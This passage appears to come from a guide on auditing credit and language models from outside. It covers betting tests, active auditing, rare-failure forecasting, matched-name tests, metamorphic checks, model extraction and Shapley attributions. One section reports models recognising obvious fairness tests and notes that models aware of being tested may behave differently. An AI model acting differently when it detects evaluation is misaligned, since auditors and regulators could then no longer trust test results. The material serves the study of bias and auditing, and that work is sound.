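To test for a gap above a tolerance ε, the sceptic splits the money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, with ε deducted from the winnings in every round. The average waiting time grows roughly with 1/(gap − ε)². For the lender's 7-point gap and 5-point tolerance, that means around 9,000 pairs, so the flexibility doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed when the gap is close to the tolerance.

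The main reason to use this test for monitoring is that it still works if the model or the applicants change during the audit. In one experiment, researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test kept its false alarm guarantee, while a conventional test corrected for repeated looks exceeded its stated rate. But a sceptic who never reaches $20 has not shown that the model is fair. To certify that it is, the auditor would have to assume that the gap is above the tolerance and bet against that assumption.

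### Choosing the most informative cases

The checks described so far select every case at random. In active auditing, the auditor uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next query. This can save a great many queries if the auditor knows what kind of model is being tested.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, show that an auditor who chooses each query can need far fewer than one who samples at random. Estimating an approval gap within ε by random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². If the model is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs and approves anyone above a cut-off, the auditor can instead vary one input at a time and find the value where the decision flips by halving the range with each query. For d inputs and well-behaved data, this takes a number of queries proportional to d × log(1/ε). With ten inputs and a precision of one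 percentage point, the steps of their method add up to about 550 queries, compared with about 37,000 for a random sample at the lender's approval rates.

That saving requires the auditor to know that the model is linear and that applicants follow a normal distribution with known averages and spreads. Real loan applicants don't follow such a distribution, and many credit models aren't linear. Yan and Zhang also prove that for sufficiently complex classes of model, any method sometimes needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, so random sampling is close to the best possible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) extends this to models flexible enough to fit any data, for which no strategy beats random sampling.

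Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, apply the idea to language models with a method called BAFA. It measures the gap between two groups in AUROC (how well the model ranks cases) rather than in approval rates. BAFA starts with a small set of queries and trains two surrogates, which are simple models that imitate the answers so far. One has the largest gap consistent with those answers and the other has the smallest. BAFA then queries the cases on which the surrogates disagree most, retrains them and repeats until their gaps are close.

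On a hate speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately made biased, BAFA reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, while stratified sampling took 5,956. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries to reach the same error and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The gap was smaller with a looser target of 0.05, which took BAFA 148 queries and stratified sampling 212. For the first 100 or so queries, BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling.

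These counts record when the average error across 20 runs fell below the target. The researchers could calculate that error only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to use the distance between the two surrogates instead. On the hate speech data, the true gap lay between the surrogates more than 95% of the time, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the small surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues say that the interval between the surrogates is no guarantee in such cases.

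*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes another method, in which the auditor submits one case from each group together and receives only the differences between the answers. The auditor keeps a list of candidate patterns of difference and queries only cases on which the remaining candidates disagree. After 1,000 queries on criminal justice, credit and student records, the method's error was generally well below that of random sampling. In a two-group test on the criminal justice data, the error was 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method, a difference too small to matter for any lender's tolerance.

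A vendor might accept this kind of audit more readily, because the auditor never sees an individual decision. The method also shows where gaps are largest, for example among people with several previous arrests. But its accuracy depends on whether the list of candidates includes something close to the truth.

An auditor can also use early results to decide how to divide a budget between several questions. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* tests whether a model needs each of its inputs by replacing that input with a constant and measuring how much the results change. It treats the choice of which input to test next as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice of which slot machine to play.

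The drawback of hand-picking cases is that any conclusion about the population depends on the surrogate or the assumed class of models. Cases picked to measure one gap may also be useless for anything else, whereas an auditor can use a random sample of loan files to answer questions that nobody had thought of when drawing it. If every case had a known, non-zero chance of selection, the auditor can correct the estimate by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be picked, as Chugg and colleagues do. BAFA always takes the cases with the most disagreement, so the others have no chance of selection in that round and weighting can't correct for their absence.

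Active selection adds little to the lender's own audit, because the lender can run all 7,700 shadow applications through its model in minutes, and the expensive part of a policy check is the officers' time. The method suits outside auditors who pay for each query or face a limit on queries, but even they should set aside part of the budget for random cases.

### Failures too rare to sample

A fault that affects one application in 100,000 would affect one of the lender's customers about once every two years. The officers would have to check 300,000 files, or six years of applications, to rule it out with a clean sample. This may not matter much for one lender, but it matters a great deal for a language model that answers billions of queries, or when a rare failure could kill someone.

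One response is directed search, in which the auditor deliberately looks for failures instead of relying on random samples. The auditor might alter applications step by step to push the system towards a wrong answer, or have a language model write difficult ones. This search does not give a failure rate by itself, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it may find failures so unusual that they would never occur in practice.

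After a search finds a fault, the auditor can often estimate how frequently it occurs. Suppose a search reveals that the model wrongly refuses some applicants who have two employers. The lender finds 120 such applicants among last year's 50,000 applications. Its officers check 40 of the 120 at random and find that the model wrongly refuses 30. The fault therefore causes about 90 wrong refusals a year (120 × 0.75). A random check of 300 of the year's applications would have had a 58% chance of missing it. The figure of 90 covers only this fault, so it is only a lower bound on the model's total errors.

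Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that have not yet appeared. Their method relies on the fact that a language model's answers vary. A query that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one if someone asked it a thousand times, so each query has its own probability of failure. The auditor measures this probability for a few hundred or thousand test queries and looks at how it rises among the worst of them. The steps are:

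1. For each query, the auditor estimates the failure probability p by asking repeatedly, or reads it from the model's own output probabilities if these are available.
2. The auditor converts p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, the auditor plots ψ against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions these points lie near a straight line.
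4. The auditor extends the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and converts the score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst query in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. Then −ln p, where p is the failure probability, falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will fail about 5% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

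Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but such forecasts can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

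Most of these tests used the model's output probabilities, which an auditor with black-box access doesn't have. In a smaller test that used only repeated answers, the researchers needed at least 100 answers per query. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The method doesn't work for a conventional credit model, which always gives the same application the same decision, so each application's failure probability is either 0 or 1. It could help a lender that uses a language model to read payslips. The lender could have the model read each of 1,000 payslips 100 times, measure the error rates on the payslips it misreads most often, and extrapolate to a year's applications.

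The forecast assumes that future queries will be of the same kind as the test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a 2026 paper on using training to make such forecasts more accurate, notes that the forecast will tend to be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input. A payslip format that the lender has never seen would have this effect.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare failures directly. The method samples answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reduces the weight of each failure to correct for this. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the auditor must be able to change the model's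 inner workings.

With black-box access, an auditor can imitate real use before release, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). This gives realistic failure rates, but they become less precise as failures become rarer, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). That paper's method, RARETRAP, instead combines search with estimation. It got 12 language models to use extreme amounts of computing resources and estimated how likely this was under a stated distribution of prompts. The estimate is only as good as that distribution, so a lender using the method would still need a realistic set of its own applications.

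## Comparing cases that differ in one detail

A random sample can show that the lender's model approves 62% of one group and 55% of another, but not whether the model reacts to group membership, because the groups may also differ in income, debts and borrowing history. To find out, the auditor needs matched pairs, each made up of two inputs that are identical except for the one detail being tested. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, and it approves one version and refuses the other, the changed detail must have caused the different result.

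### From job advertisements to software

Researchers in Britain had published tests with fictitious job applications by 1970, but the best-known experiment took place in Boston and Chicago. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in Chicago didn't associate with the expected race.

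Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap equalled the effect of about eight more years of experience. For most advertisements, the employer called nobody. Callbacks favoured white applicants for 111 advertisements and Black applicants for 46.

Earlier researchers had sent trained actors to job interviews, but two people never match exactly, and actors who know the purpose of a study may let it affect their behavior. Résumés avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan could hardly send one employer the same résumé under two names, so they assigned names at random across many employers. An auditor testing a model can submit copies of a case that differ only in the detail being tested, as long as each goes in a separate session so that the model can't compare them.

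### Counting the split decisions

Suppose the lender uses a language model to assess whole applications, including letters and payslips. The auditor submits 500 applications twice, once with a name common in group 1 and once with a name common in group 2. The model gives both versions the same decision in 482 pairs. Of the other 18 pairs, 14 favour group 1 and 4 favour group 2.

The 482 agreements are no evidence that the model favours either group. If names made no difference on average, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, in its exact form, asks how often 18 tosses would come out at least this unevenly:

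- Chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses = (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 262,144 = 0.015
- Two-sided p = 2 × 0.015 = 0.03

The approval gap is (14 − 4) ÷ 500, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If the auditor had compared 500 applicants from one group with 500 different applicants from the other, the margin would have been about 6 points. Pairing narrows the margin because it removes the differences between applicants. Without it, the auditor would need about 13 times as many cases for the same precision.

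A p-value of 0.03 is fairly weak evidence, especially if the name was one of 20 details the auditor tested. The Bonferroni threshold would then be 0.0025.

The total number of splits matters as well as their direction. If nine had favoured each group, the approval gap would be zero, but 18 people's loans might still have depended on their names. With a language model, some splits may also be random. The auditor can measure this by submitting each application twice without changes. If the unchanged copies also split about 18 times in 500, the name probably isn't causing extra splits, although it might still be making them favour one group more often.

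### What a new name leaves unchanged

The 14 to 4 result suggests that the model reacts to names on these applications. It doesn't show why, since a name can suggest social class or age as well as race. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the rest of the application, because the applicant's postcode, school and employer, which may all be correlated with race, stay the same when the name changes.

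This matters most for conventional scoring models. If a model never receives the applicant's name, it will produce no split decisions however many name pairs the lender tests, so the lender would learn nothing from the test, regardless of how the model uses postcodes.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead. They started with real US mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and copied each one, replacing the area's details with those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. The two areas had similar incomes relative to the region. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open language models. Three of the four refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where one model refused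 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions, but its reasons differed between the two versions. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies, and an applicant can't do much with so vague a reason. Another model cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history. If the lender's system produces reasons for refusal, the auditor should compare those too.

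These gaps may be larger than a lender would see. The applications lacked credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Each application also explicitly stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, which is a much stronger signal than a postcode. In addition, the models were far smaller than those a lender would probably choose.

Changing one detail but not the others it correlates with can also produce a profile unlike any real person. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, object for this reason to changing an applicant's race while keeping the same postcode. They instead match each applicant with the most similar real person in the other group, using financial details such as income and debt, and reject the match if the two are too different. Both must also have the same recorded outcome, but a lender has no recorded outcome for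 people it refused.

Pairs of real people are more plausible than edited copies, but the two people differ in many ways. If the model approves one and refuses the other, the auditor can't tell which difference was responsible. Copies that differ in one detail are therefore better for testing whether that detail matters, while real matches better show how similar people from different groups fare. Neither method replaces measuring the approval gap across all applicants, which includes the effect of every detail correlated with group membership. Neither can detect bias inside a model whose outputs look fair, which is the subject of *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026).

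### Changes with a known effect

Changing a name shouldn't affect the decision, but other changes should move it in a known direction. Software engineers call both kinds of check metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reissue of the 1998 report that introduced the idea, recommends building new tests from cases that a program has apparently handled correctly. The tester needs to know only how the two outputs should be related, not the correct output for either case. This helps a lender, which can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid but knows that a pay rise shouldn't count against her.

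Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought such checks together in CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. In a user study, people who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. For the lender, the tests might look like this:

| Change to the application | Expected result | Possible exception or false alarm |
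|---|---|---|
| Income rises | The score doesn't fall | Very high incomes may come with irregular earnings |
| Debt payments rise | The score doesn't rise | The lender may treat a person with no debts as having no track record |
| The applicant's letter has new wording | Same decision | The new wording may change a fact |
| A payslip arrives as a scan | Same decision | The scan may be hard to read |
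| The name changes | Same decision | The name may no longer match the payslip |

The income exception comes from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), which notes that exceptionally high incomes sometimes go with volatile self-employment and can legitimately lower the estimated chance of repayment. The lender should therefore decide in advance where each rule applies. It might require that scores never fall as income rises from $20,000 to $200,000, and have a loan officer review applicants with higher incomes.

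To test that rule, the auditor can take 100 applications and raise the income on each in steps of $1,000, which needs 18,100 queries. Testing a single $1 increase on each application could easily miss a dip in the score elsewhere in the range. The auditor should also ask for scores, because approve-or-refuse answers reveal a dip only if the score crosses the cut-off.

If the number of queries is limited, the auditor can search for violations. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes fitting a decision tree to the model's answers, finding cases where the tree breaks the rule, and testing those cases on the real model. A violation in the real model is conclusive, but finding none is weaker evidence because the tree is only an approximation and may not reproduce the fault. Even a model that never breaks the rule can have disparate impact, as *Measuring Learned Monotone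 Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out, because the rule controls only the direction in which each input moves the score.

Expected-change tests give less clear results on text. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports mixed results from about 560,000 of them on three language models. One difficulty is tracing a failure to its cause, which in ordinary software is a line of code but in a language model may lie anywhere in its billions of parameters. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that such tests caught 11% of the failures that conventional testing missed, but that some false alarms were unavoidable. A reviewer should read the failed pairs before the lender counts them as errors.

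### Language models and loan applications

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of language models on mortgage applications. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications, combining two races with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the application described the borrower as Black, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. When the researchers signaled race through names instead of stating it, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. Changing the applicant's city to one with more Black residents raised the suggested rate by 0.06 points and had no reliable effect on approvals.

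Those models are outdated, but the comparison is still useful. A name is a weak signal of race, so a model that shows only a small gap between names may still react strongly to a more explicit signal. The approval gap also grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. An auditor who tests only applicants who would easily be approved will miss most of an effect like this.

In the same study, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest gap by about 60%. A lender shouldn't rely on such instructions, because they can also widen the gap. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood characteristics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The lender therefore has to rerun its matched pairs after every change to the instructions, including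 changes meant to make the model fairer.

An auditor usually chooses which details to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice and tested seven language models, using 2,500 synthetic applications for the loan task. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests concepts that might affect decisions, such as religion or a formal writing style.
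2. For each concept, it writes one version of an application that emphasises the concept and one that removes or reverses it. Another model discards concepts whose versions differ in other ways too.
3. The model under test decides both versions and explains its reasoning. McNemar's test, corrected for the number of concepts, shows whether the splits favour one side.
4. The procedure drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the split cases. What remains are influences that the model mostly leaves unmentioned.

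Five of the seven models favoured female loan applicants, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. An auditor using a standard list of protected groups might never have tested for language proficiency. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other, without mentioning religion in either.

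Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure on a model secretly instructed to favour or penalise particular concepts. The procedure found 85% of these planted biases and always got their direction right. It can still miss any concept that the first model doesn't suggest, and some of its pairs were odd, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. A lender should also skip step 4, or at least report what that step removes, because refusing an applicant over their religion is no better when the model's output openly gives that reason.

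### When the format changes the result

Bowen and colleagues found a penalty for Black applicants, while Arcuschin and colleagues found that race effects, where they appeared, favoured minorities. Both the models and the questions had changed between the two studies. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested how much the question alone can matter by giving 14 models requests for financial aid under different names. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white ones, and there was no effect for Black claimants.

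The models also divided $10,000 among claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, most models nearly always split the money equally. When the requests described different situations, which made the purpose of the test less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. An audit that used only requests that differed in the names would have made these models look fairer than they were.

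In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: the open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each field, they paired each of 12 applications or patient descriptions with each of 40 names. The models rated them one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in sets of four. Some sets were obvious tests, with one application under four names. Others mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each racial group had every quality level and list position equally often.

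The researchers didn't find the reversal. They had planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones and women with men, in three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated credit applications 0.045 points higher under Black names than under white ones. The 95% interval before correction, from 0.016 to 0.074, excludes zero, so a small advantage for applicants with Black names may exist.

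How much this reassures a lender depends on how small an effect the study could detect. In lending, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.042 points in ratings or 0.132 positions in rankings. Lukk's ranking penalty was 0.067 positions, so the study could have missed a penalty of that size in loan rankings. The researchers ruled out a penalty that large in hiring, where they collected far more data. They give a detection limit for yes-or-no decisions in hiring but not in lending, where approval or refusal matters most.

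Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It couldn't reliably distinguish added disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the disputed effects are about that size.

List order had a clearer effect than any name. Applicants at the top of a list gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. In standardised units, this was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although there isn't enough data to tell which is really larger. A lender that asks a model to rank applications should shuffle them first.

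The models identified all of the obvious tests as fairness tests when choosing from a list of possible purposes, and 89% when describing the purpose in their own words. But the list itself suggested the answer, because the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of mixed sets that contained no demographic contrast. In their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised tests as fairness tests.

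The models gave equal ranks to the applications in every set where they were identical or differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie was the correct answer, so the obvious sets contained no information about how a model would rank applicants who really differed. Models that recognise tests may behave differently in them, but these equal rankings don't prove that.

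New wording for the instructions seemed at first to lower hiring ratings for applicants with Black names by 0.32 points. But because of a scheduling mistake, the smaller set of cases used for this test had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, these applications scored 2.96 on average, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. This mistake is easy to make, and an auditor who didn't check for it would have reported a serious bias that didn't exist.

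### Setting up matched pairs at the lender

A lender that plans to use a language model should run its main test in the exact format it will use. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten older open models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and found that accuracy and gender gaps both changed when the same records appeared as sentences instead of lists of fields. Vohra and Ravikiran, however, found no difference when models returned decisions through a software command instead of text. Auditors can't tell in advance which changes will matter, so they should repeat the test with at least one other layout, one other wording and, if the model ranks applicants, several list orders. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) treats document format as a separate expected-change test, in which a different file type shouldn't produce a substantially different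 answer.

The pairs should come from a random sample of real applications, with the name changed in every supporting document. The auditor can add a separate batch of applications near the cut-off, where a small effect is more likely to change the decision. This batch will produce more pairs with different decisions, but the auditor shouldn't use it to estimate the gap among all applicants.

An auditor can plant a disparity to check whether the test is large enough to detect it. If the true pattern matches the earlier example, with 14 splits per 500 pairs favouring group 1 and 4 favouring group 2, a test with 500 pairs would detect it only about six times in ten, and one with 1,000 pairs about nine times in ten. The auditor can confirm this by reversing a known share of one group's approvals in a copy of the results and running the analysis again. To test the whole process, they can secretly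 instruct a copy of the model to penalise one group, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. If the audit misses a planted gap as large as the lender's tolerance, a clean result on the real model is only weak evidence that its gap is within that tolerance.

Before comparing decisions, the auditor should check that each application appeared equally often under each group's names, and that the average original scores of the applications match across groups. The auditor should repeat the check after removing any failed responses, because one group may have more of them. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white borrower but only 74% of those about a Black borrower. Dropping the unanswered requests would have left the two groups with different applications and hidden that the model often gave no answer for Black borrowers.

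## Working out how a model reaches its decisions

A matched pair can show that income affects the lender's decisions, but not how much income an applicant needs or whether the amount depends on her debts. To find that out, the auditor submits many related inputs and infers a rule from the answers. The auditor wants rules that hold for many applicants, but usually has to start with a single applicant.

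### Searching for a cut-off

The simplest method is to vary one input and leave the rest alone. Suppose an applicant has debts of $15,000, and the model refuses her if the auditor enters an income of $20,000 but approves her at $60,000. The decision must change somewhere in between. The auditor tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range that contains the change, and repeats.

| Query | Income entered | Decision | Cut-off lies between |
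|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | Approve | $20,000 and $40,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | Refuse | $30,000 and $40,000 |
| 3 | $35,000 | Approve | $30,000 and $35,000 |
| 4 | $32,500 | Refuse | $32,500 and $35,000 |
| 5 | $33,750 | Approve | $32,500 and $33,750 |
| 6 | $33,125 | Refuse | $33,125 and $33,750 |
| 7 | $33,438 | Approve | $33,125 and $33,438 |
| 8 | $33,281 | Refuse | $33,281 and $33,438 |
| 9 | $33,360 | Approve | $33,281 and $33,360 |

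Nine yes-or-no queries are enough to locate the cut-off to within $100 in a $40,000 range. The number needed is log₂(range ÷ precision), rounded up, and log₂(40,000 ÷ 100) is about 8.6.

The cut-off of about $33,300 holds only for this applicant's other details, so it would be a mistake to report it as the lender's minimum income. If the auditor changes the applicant's debts to $18,000, the same search ends near $40,000. With debts of $12,000, it ends near $26,700. In all three cases the debts are 45% of the cut-off income, so the model probably limits debt as a share of income and has no minimum income.

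The search also assumes that the decision changes only once. If the model approves her at $34,000, refuses her at $45,000 and approves her again at $50,000, the search will find one of these changes and miss the others. A few extra queries on either side of the cut-off reduce the chance of missing a change.

### Recovering a whole formula

A score contains much more information than a yes or no. Many lenders have traditionally used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

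p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The auditor can undo the conversion by calculating ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which equals the total inside the brackets. Each query then gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d unknown weights and one unknown constant, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. Here is an example with two inputs:

| Income | Debts | Probability of repayment | Odds of repayment |
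|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $10,000 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 88.9% | 8 to 1 |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | 66.7% | 2 to 1 |

An extra $10,000 of income doubles the odds, and an extra $10,000 of debt halves them. The auditor can now calculate any applicant's score. For someone with an income of $50,000 and debts of $30,000, the odds double twice and halve twice, so her probability is 80% again.

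Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy logistic models trained on a range of datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies matched every decision they tested. The risk of such theft is one reason a vendor might limit an auditor's queries.

Other kinds of model take more work. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups through a series of questions, and the researchers used the confidence value attached to each group to tell which one an input had reached. They then varied the inputs to find each group's boundaries. They used 1,150 queries to a commercial service to make an exact copy of a tree built from German credit records. They needed 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown numbers almost perfectly. When a service returned only decisions, without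 scores, they sometimes needed up to 100 times as many queries.

A model is hard to recover if it has many interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the values of others. Consider a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs. If it adds up weights, an auditor can recover it with 21 score queries. If every combination of inputs can have its own unrelated score, the auditor has to try all 1,048,576 combinations. Most credit models are somewhere between these extremes, and an auditor with black-box access may not know where.

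### Fitting a surrogate model

An auditor who can't recover a model exactly can fit a surrogate model to its answers instead. The steps are:

1. The auditor runs a random sample of applications through the lender's model and records its decisions.
2. The auditor fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to those decisions. The aim is to predict what the lender's model will decide, whether or not the decision is right.
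3. The auditor measures fidelity, the share of new applications on which the two models agree.

A surrogate can have high fidelity overall and still be badly wrong about some groups. Suppose a short tree agrees with the lender's model on 96% of decisions. It then disagrees with the model on 2,000 of the 50,000 applicants a year. If all 2,000 are self-employed, and self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants, the tree is wrong about 40% of self-employed applicants.

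One way around this is to fit a separate surrogate for each applicant. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) does this and is one of the two methods that researchers have studied most in credit scoring, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). It creates altered copies z of an application x, gets the model's score f(z) for each, and finds the simple model g that minimises

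Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² ÷ σ²)

The weight π(z) makes close copies count for more, and Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. The coefficients of g are the explanation. The analyst chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, and this choice can change the explanation. If the score drops sharply when debts reach 45% of income, debt may appear to have no effect on the score of an applicant at 30% when the neighbourhood is narrow, but a strong effect when it is wide.

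### Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one on £45,000. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, think the EU's Court of Justice had this kind of explanation in mind in a 2025 ruling on credit scores.

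To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues look for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the applicant needs and d is the distance between the real and altered applications. They raise λ in steps until the altered application's score is close enough to y′. Their distance measure adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is a measure of how much that input usually varies between people:

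d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 and has debts of $15,000, or 50% of her income. Under a 45% limit, she would qualify if she earned about $3,333 more or owed $1,500 less. If the MAD is $12,000 for income and $4,000 for debts, the distance is 0.28 for the income change and 0.38 for the debt change, so the method would select the income change. But she might find it much easier to pay off $1,500. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the single closest one.

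The search can also produce counterfactuals that no real person could match. Wachter and colleagues tested it on a model that predicted law students' grades and coded race as 0 or 1, and some of the first results had fractional or negative values for race. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the model was using race.

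They ran their searches with the kind of optimiser developers use to train models. It relies on gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in each input. An auditor with black-box access has to estimate gradients from queries or search by trial and error. Searching each input in turn for the cut-off where the decision changes will find any counterfactual that requires changing only one input.

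### Measuring the influence of each input

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure an input's influence by replacing it with values drawn at random from the population while keeping everything else the same:

Influence of input i = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with i randomised)

Q can be one person's chance of approval, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. If the lender's approval gap is 7 points and falls to 4 when the auditor randomises postcodes, postcode's influence on the gap is 3 points.

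Randomising one input at a time helps to separate the effects of inputs that usually go together. Datta and colleagues imagine a removals firm that hires few women, using software that receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. If randomising gender leaves women's hiring rate unchanged but randomising lifting ability raises it, the software is using lifting ability.

Testing one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that act together. In an experiment with a model that classified people by income, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input influenced the result. The model's answer for these people changed only if several inputs changed together.

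The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the auditor could randomise the inputs:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs already randomised, and v is the chance that randomising a set changes the decision. In Datta's article for a general audience, *Did Artificial Intelligence Deny You Credit?* (Fortune, 2017), a lender approves anyone who meets two of three conditions: a credit score above 600, a car and a repaid home loan. Alice has a score of 730 but no car or home loan, so the lender refuses her.

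Suppose that 80% of applicants have a high enough score, 50% own a car and 10% have repaid a home loan, independently of each other. The auditor can then calculate how much randomising car ownership adds to Alice's chance of approval:

| Inputs already randomised | Chance before | Chance after | Added by car ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two orders) | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Credit score | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
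| Home loan | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| Both (two orders) | 8% | 45% | 37 points |

The average over the six orders is 43 points. The same calculation gives 7 points for the home loan and −5 for the credit score, which counts in Alice's favour. Not having a car is therefore the main reason for her refusal.

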